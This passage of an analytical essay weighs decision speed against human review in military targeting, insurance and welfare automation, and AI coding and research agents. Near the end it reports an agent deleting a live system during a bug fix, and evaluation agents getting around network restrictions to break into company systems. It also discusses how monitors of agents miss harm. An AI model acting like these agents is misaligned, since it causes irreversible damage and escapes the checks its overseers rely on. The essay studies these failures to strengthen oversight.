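Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, who agree that the intelligence was old. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said that CENTCOM had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an official said that one analyst had identified the building as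 a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who prepared the targets didn't know.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a more damaging account that three sources gave CNN in July. The sources said that the targeting platform repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency".

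The accounts differ on whether AI was to blame. O'Connor says media reports have mentioned overreliance on it. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images that a computer might have spotted. Officials who want more AI in targeting and critics of military AI both have a stake in the answer, so the question is hard to settle without the Pentagon's report.

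On any of these accounts, though, step 2 of the argument was false for this target. The US had about ten years to notice the fence. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new images of a site, 125 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. Commanders may have had good military reasons to strike many places at once, before Iran could respond, but that required launching the missiles quickly, not checking the targets quickly.

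The US had also reduced the staff who might have done the checking. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that the military must not attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence meant failing to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

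Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI could speed up these errors if it simply copies what the military already does. Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Such a check would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could reveal other out-of-date entries on the same list.

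### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found the program was right about 90% of the time.

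The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and Israeli rules. The two accounts could partly be reconciled if the rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it. Outsiders can't test this without records of how long the reviews took.

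If the officers' account is accurate, the review could hardly have corrected the program's main error, because knowing that someone is a man is almost no help in judging whether he is a militant. With a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 people who didn't belong on it. The army could estimate that number from the sample, but couldn't use the sample to work out who those people were.

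An army at war could have made time for a longer review. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 16 days. Ten minutes might still be far too little to decide whether to kill someone. But the problem was the volume of names, and the army could have reduced it by adding analysts or attacking fewer people.

### Did civilian harm fall when AI arrived?

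Maven's early use gives some reason to doubt that better detection will spare civilians, as supporters of military AI hope. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 at a base used by US special forces. Civilian harm was higher after the software was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced the harm.

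A rise after the software arrived doesn't show that the software caused it. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare them with other strikes from the same months. President Trump also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the US reported 35 strikes that year and 63 in 2019. More strikes could have killed more civilians even if each one had become safer. The study gives more reason to doubt a confident claim that AI had made strikes safer than to believe that it made them more dangerous.

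Shabibi also describes one case in which AI did play a part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what the vehicle was doing there.

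### Was the speed worth it?

Cooper claims that the US achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region, which would mean that fast targeting served its purpose.

Feldstein thinks leaders have confused pace and scale with victory. Targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible, but they don't assess whether hitting them will win the war. O'Connor reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. In June, Turse (2026) had already argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the US had achieved none of the president's stated goals.

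Cooper's claim is easier to defend because it sets a lower standard. An attack on 13,000 targets will almost certainly degrade an army, and Iran might have done more damage to its neighbours if the US had struck more slowly. But Iran could evidently still threaten shipping and US bases in November, so Cooper's objective was at best partly met. Feldstein is more convincing about the war as a whole.

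An army that strikes faster also runs out of targets sooner. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If the US had struck 100 targets a day, instead of the actual average of 342, it would have needed 130 days to strike 13,000 and would have finished in early July. A slower campaign would have given Iran more chances to move its launchers and aircraft. The delay would have mattered much less for buildings, which can't move, and checking old intelligence is most useful for buildings.

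### Flash wars and the slower side

Scharre and others worry about a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another the way trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Suppose each of two countries has a system that answers an attack within two seconds by firing 1.5 times as many missiles as were fired at it. After one accidental launch, the tenth response would be a volley of about 58 missiles. It would come within 20 seconds, before the countries' leaders could speak to each other.

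There are no recorded flash wars, so there is little evidence about them. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, ran a war game in 2020 in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can show how this escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

A limit on how many missiles a system can fire without human approval could break the cycle. If one country set its limit at ten, the exchange in the example would pause within 14 seconds. Unlike a market-wide trading halt, such a limit doesn't require the other country to agree. The objection is that an enemy who knew about the limit could fire a large volley, then attack again while the first country waited for approval.

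Slower intelligence work can also cause a crisis. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report about an analysis whose human author relied on false claims from an AI model. The danger came from a failure to verify those claims, so a rule against automatic firing would not have prevented it.

Some people argue that restraint is a luxury because the slower side loses. Countries are in the same position as the trading firms that had to buy speed because their rivals might, except that a country that falls behind could lose a war. In March Cooper said AI was helping US leaders to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". The argument for speed is convincing for missile defence and for targets that soon disappear. An army that takes 30 minutes to find a mobile launcher and approve a strike will not hit one that moves after ten.

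But in the same example, fast software can leave more room for judgement. Suppose it cuts the time to find the launcher from 20 minutes to one, and the missile needs four minutes to arrive. The officers now have five minutes to look for civilians nearby, when previously they had none. They lose that benefit if their commanders use the time saved to attack more launchers.

The argument is also weaker for a war than for a single exchange of fire. Iran had no targeting system to match Maven and lost its supreme leader and thousands of other targets within weeks, but it was still fighting in November.

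### The talks in Geneva

Governments discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, which ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that a civil society coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block one. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

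US and Russian opposition was already known in September, when Le Poidevin (2026) described it in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty kept weakening their text to win the two countries over. At around two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three the draft proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument and did not mention prohibitions. Løvold sees this as a veto over any future binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward".

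The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It had warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the conference, that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on what they target, where and how long they operate, and how much force they use, as well as human supervisors who can step in and switch them off in time. A ship's Phalanx could probably meet most of these conditions, since the crew decide when and in which directions it may fire at missiles.

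US policy requires less. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate or how long that judgement should take.

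Both the directive and the Geneva talks are mainly about autonomous weapons. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so a treaty might not have applied to the strike on Minab. A rule for systems like Maven would have to cover the human review, for example by requiring someone to check any intelligence more than a year old before a strike and to record the name of anyone who waives the check.

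## Benefits, insurance claims and credit: decisions that could wait

Most decisions about benefits, insurance and loans can wait. A health insurer loses very little by taking another day over a bill for a blood test, whereas a missile launcher may move while officers check the target. Some decisions are urgent, such as whether a bank should approve a card payment while the customer stands at the till. But organisations mainly hurry because they have a great many cases and pay staff by the hour. Step 1 of the argument, that the benefits of automation depend on speed, is therefore weakest here.

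### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In early 2022 the US insurer Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had shown a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. One of Cigna's doctors had signed the refusal letter, which described the test as not "medically necessary". In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that this doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

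Cigna has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the codes on a bill with a list of the diagnoses that justify each test. If they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

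300,000 refusals take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would be inefficient.

One of Cigna's estimates gives a rough idea of how much the speed was worth. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor paid $200 an hour had spent ten minutes on each of these claims, the reviews would have cost about $590,000, and Cigna would have kept $1.8 million of the saving, minus whatever it paid on claims the doctor approved. On these numbers, most of the saving came from refusing the claims, rather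 than from refusing them in a second. But former executives said that a traditional refusal, which involved a clerk and a nurse as well as a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, more than the $135 it would save. If no cheaper review was possible, Cigna could save money on this test only by barely reviewing the claims.

In its reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors for about 50 cheap tests and treatments. According to the company, a refusal doesn't deny patients care because they have already had the treatment, and most pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them. It also said the software only matches codes and is not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that, according to Cigna, a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives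 no more than 50 at a time.

A limit of 50 per batch doesn't lengthen the review, and Cigna's public replies don't give another figure for the time its doctors spend. The claim that PxDx speeds up payment is also hard to apply to the nerve test, since Cigna had been paying for it every time. Cigna's argument that the stakes are lower than for a refusal of treatment is stronger.

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading. He wrote that the plan's wording doesn't allow Cigna to leave the decision to an algorithm merely because a doctor "pushes the button" at the end. He let some claims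 continue, but dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits and removed three plaintiffs whose bills had not gone through PxDx. At this stage, a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October and that written arguments continue until March 2027. The court is therefore unlikely to decide before spring whether the case can cover everyone affected. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

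### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to try to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the scheme spread income figures from the tax office evenly over a longer period.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Compared with this average, she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights she was unemployed.

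She then had to prove that the average was wrong. If she couldn't, the system recorded a debt, and the government could deduct it from later benefits or take her tax refund. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) writes that staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, whereas Robodebt produced 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also found the automation extremely rigid because the software could only take set actions on the data it received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

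In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of those people. Carney uses the inquiry's larger count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or write off. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and the one the court approved in 2026 adds as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. AAP, the Australian news agency, puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

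Robodebt's fault was in a rule that people had chosen. An official who applied the same average by hand would have calculated the same false debt, so the case isn't evidence that machines judge worse than people. Automation made the harm much greater because it applied the rule about 50 times as often, and without an official who might have asked for a payslip.

People also had years to stop the scheme. Government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal later rejected debts based on averaging in numerous cases. According to Carney, the government did not appeal these rulings, which kept them from public attention. After-the-fact control was available, but the people who could have used it ignored the rulings, and some of the harm was irreversible by the time they acted. The court said there were many documented cases of deaths connected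 to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers bereaved people who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

Compensation also involves a choice between speed and care, but the people who would have to wait make that choice themselves. Most people who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without providing evidence, and the court expects these fixed payments to be complete by February 2027. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more money but could take until July 2028.

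### Who spends the time that the institution saves

Both cases fit Susser's idea of displacement, that speeding up one part of a process can move the work elsewhere. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after his test, and Cigna paid.

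Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, or 15,000 appeals for 300,000 refusals. If each appeal took the patient and their doctor three hours between them, the appeals would take 45,000 hours, while Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. If each person who received a Robodebt letter spent three hours looking for old payslips, 20,000 letters a week would have taken up the working time of about 1,600 people.

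Few people complete an appeal. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 faulty Robodebt decisions reached the external tribunal. People had to ask for an internal review first, and nobody knows how many gave up when that failed.

There is also no public figure for how many PxDx refusals Cigna reverses. The best comparison comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that in 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed may have been right more often. Still, the insurers reversed nearly 10% of all their refusals. Some of these reversals may reflect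 missing paperwork that a doctor later supplied rather than a bad first judgement.

A low appeal rate is poor evidence that decisions are accurate, and it gives an organisation little reason to improve them. Suppose a regulator fined an insurer $100 for each refusal overturned on appeal. If patients appealed 5% of refusals and won 80% of those appeals, the fine would average only $4 per refusal. An auditor who checked a random sample of refusals would also find mistakes made against people who never appealed.

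### Approving quickly and refusing slowly

Slow decisions harm people too. The US Social Security Administration estimated that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. Many were seriously ill and would have died anyway, but some spent their last months without money they were owed.

Officials can also be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers at one Miami court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the judges' cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A program that applied one rule to everybody would remove the luck of which judge they got, but the rule could still be wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

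Many reformers would let software approve the clear cases and send every possible refusal to a person. Cigna's PxDx system already has this design. Cigna says that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. If the other 6% correspond to ProPublica's 300,000 refusals, the software handled about 5 million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them without taking up a doctor's time. Cigna could have paid those claims just as quickly and still had doctors spend five minutes on each refusal.

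The results are good for approvals but, on ProPublica's evidence, very poor for refusals. The design protects people only if reviewers properly examine the claims that the software didn't approve. A reviewer who receives only those claims already knows the software's answer, and experiments suggest that seeing a wrong answer first makes people worse at correcting it. An insurer could mix in some unmarked claims that the software would have paid. If reviewers refused nearly all of those too, they would clearly not be reading them.

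Automatic approval can also cause harm. If a program pays a benefit to someone who doesn't qualify, the government may demand the money back years later, after the person has spent it. Robodebt began as an attempt to recover overpayments. An office that approves claims automatically therefore needs to check a sample of them soon afterwards, while any debt is still small.

### What European and UK law requires

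Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

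An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score would still count as the decision if a bank employee spent an hour on each file but a low score almost always led to a refusal.

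Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Baum and Laux point out that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to contribute to the decision, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can effectively correct the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) says most companies must comply by December 2027 and complains that nobody says how. That is a little unfair, because the Act lists what overseers must be able to do, though it doesn't say how many cases one person may oversee.

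Article 14 would probably not have applied to PxDx or Robodebt even if they had been European, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Both systems matched or averaged figures according to such rules. Article 22 would fit them better because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make more decisions by machine alone, though it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which would probably cover refusals that a doctor signs at a rate of 50 in ten seconds.

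Rights that people have to claim for themselves help only those who know about them and have the energy to use them. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, open its rules to independent experts, and consider creating a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue. Carney thinks that later Australian reforms have restored good ways to correct individual mistakes but do much less about mistakes that affect everyone. One change, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use automated decisions.

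### Would a minimum time per case work?

None of these European or UK laws sets a minimum time per case. The AI Act comes closest by requiring two people to confirm most matches made by systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, but it doesn't say how long they should take. The UK Act lets ministers define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so they could introduce a minimum time without a new Act.

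Organisations already have records that show whether reviewers are too slow, and they could use the same records to enforce a minimum review time. According to a report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for approving treatment in advance and four and a half for decisions about leaving hospital. A former employee recalled doctors complaining that they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes.

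One objection to a ten-minute rule is that a reviewer can open a file, do something else, and click "refuse" when the time is up. Even honest reviewers don't always use extra time well, which is one reason to share Green's doubts about oversight policies. Koulu (2020) warns in *Human Control over Automation* that once human oversight becomes a legal procedure, it will be harder to challenge whether it works. A ten-minute rule could make bad refusals look legitimate.

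Cases also vary too much for a single minimum review time. A claim with a missing date of birth may need 30 seconds, while a disputed disability may need a day. A minimum short enough for the easy cases would not ensure enough time for the hard cases, and a longer one would create queues.

Limiting reviewers' workload would avoid some of these problems. If a reviewer could sign no more than 36 refusals in a six-hour day, each refusal would get ten minutes on average, and the reviewer could spend less time on easy files and more on hard ones. The doctor who refused van Terheyden's claim signed 121,000 refusals in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. Under such a limit, an insurer would have to hire more doctors or, as Cigna did before PxDx, pay more of the cheap claims. Its customers might then pay slightly higher premiums.

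A regulator could also use review time as evidence without deciding how much time is enough. If reviewers take less time on average than they would need to open and read the file, the regulator could presume that no review took place and leave the organisation to prove otherwise. This test would catch an average of 1.2 seconds per case but not careless reviews that took four minutes each, which an auditor could find only by deciding a sample of the cases again.

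## AI agents that work faster than people can check them

A cap on how many refusals a reviewer may sign works because each refusal is a separate file that takes minutes to read. An AI agent's work is harder to divide into separate items for review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent asked to repair a website may read forty files, change six, run tests, change two files again and put the result online. Each step may depend on the outcome of the previous one.

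Agents combine low latency with high volume. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 lines of code in 20 minutes, and a programmer can carefully read 400 lines an hour. The programmer needs five hours to check 20 minutes of work. If the agent keeps going for eight hours, it produces 48,000 lines, which would take the programmer three 40-hour weeks to read. More programmers could share the reading, just as more reviewers could share the benefits office's files. But they could not prevent the agent from deleting a database along the way, because a command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it.

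### Approving, interrupting and walking away

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, asks users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic says that repeatedly approving requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

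That may well be true, but the 93% alone doesn't prove it. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 are bad, a careful user who studies each one will approve 930. A user who reads nothing and refuses 70 at random will also approve 930, but will stop only about five of the bad requests. To tell the two users apart, an organisation would have to know which requests were bad. It could plant some harmful ones, as the benefits office could plant errors in its files.

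Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or has to stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so they haven't necessarily given up oversight.

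The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Anthropic had Claude classify them by reason, and only 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The figures also don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that users didn't interrupt.

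Most turns are too short for this to matter much, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. In a 45-minute turn, a mistake in the third minute can affect the next 42 minutes of work before the user comes back. The agent may stop and ask first, and on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But asking only helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

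People could review only the actions that they can't undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, someone supervising an agent that takes 1,000 actions would review about eight of them, and could spend several minutes on each. The other actions would fall within a range that the organisation had approved in advance. However, Claude classified the actions and judged each one separately, and several reversible actions can together have an irreversible effect.

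*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system in order to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts and concluded that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. This resembles gradual disempowerment inside a single office. The interviews don't show how common this is, and Anthropic's data on interruptions provide some evidence to the contrary. Monitoring software catches many harmful actions that people would miss, but it also misses some.

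An agent can also outlast the reason for running it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a scheduled agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. They propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it.

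### Code that people steer but may not read

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026. Yet only 11.9% of the changes that programmers submitted for inclusion were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite parts themselves. Decrypt reported the 88% figure in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

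The figure shows that people still take part in most changes, but not that they understand them. The number of instructions measures how much help the AI needed, not how well anyone checked the result. A programmer can tell an agent that a page loads too slowly, then that a button has disappeared, then that everything looks fine, without reading a line of code. Or an agent may finish a change after one instruction, and two engineers may then spend a day examining it before release.

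People may also be steering only because the AI still gets stuck. In that case the 88% will fall as the AI improves, unless Google decides to keep people involved for the sake of control.

Programmers have unusually good ways of controlling code. Anthropic notes that they can review an agent's edits within a project later, using version control, which records each change and lets them restore the earlier version. They can also run automatic tests, and delaying the release of new code by a week usually harms no one. Step 2 of the argument, that nobody can understand a decision and change it in time, is therefore false for most code that isn't yet in use. It is more plausible for the commands an agent runs while it works.

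As AI writes faster, waiting for people to check its work seems harder to justify. Suppose a project takes 80 days to write and 20 to check, and AI then makes the writing ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, and checking has gone from 20% of the time to 71%, though it still takes 20 days. 虎嗅网 cites the principle behind this, Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. A manager who wants to save more time will consider cutting the checking, particularly if a rival skips it and finishes in eight days.

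### When AI builds AI

Laboratories also use agents to design, train and test new AI models. If each model helped to build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, people would have to check systems that arrived faster and were harder to understand.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track that pace from outside the labs. The journalist 杨 reports the company's figures for August in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. It didn't yet do any of the measured work entirely on its own. About 30,000 agents were working at once, and an automatic monitor blocked about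 one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed.

Reviewing a billion decisions for ten seconds each would have taken 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for about 17,000 people. The monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions, which 22 people could have reviewed in a month at ten minutes each. A small team can therefore study what the monitor blocks, but people can only check a sample of what it allows. The share of decisions blocked isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any harmful decisions the monitor missed.

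How much faster AI research has become as a result is harder to estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months studying the question inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

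Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. These statements could both be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, since AI may then do much of the work just to keep progress at its old pace.

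Outsiders have little chance of settling this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for its main conclusions.

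### Who can stop a laboratory?

*Who Can Say No?* is about the people in charge of AI rather than the machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time", in organisations where nobody can refuse. By their definition, control exists when particular people or institutions can notice a serious problem, dispute the decision, and block or restrict the action in time to affect the outcome. Those people or institutions must also answer for failing to use that power.

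They would ask every laboratory, investor, regulator and user of advanced AI three questions. Who inside the organisation can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

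Under the third question, control depends on time as well as on authority and outside oversight. A supervisor's full legal power to stop a model is no use if the review ends after the model's successor has replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the important doubts about the last one. They don't treat a longer check as proof of lost control.

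Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every three months, and one team needs four months to review each. After two years, the laboratory has built eight models and the team has reviewed five. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model was ready. That delay would remain unless the laboratory waited or the reviewers worked faster.

Between May and July 2026, agents in internal evaluations at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In the timing condition, the time to notice was short, but the time to understand was about two months.

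Step 2 looks false for most decisions about training and release. An agent's command may take effect in a second, but a large model takes months to train, and the company can then keep it on its own computers for as long as it likes. If nobody has time to check the model, it is because the company has chosen not to wait, as Rosenbacke and colleagues say themselves. An exception is a model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

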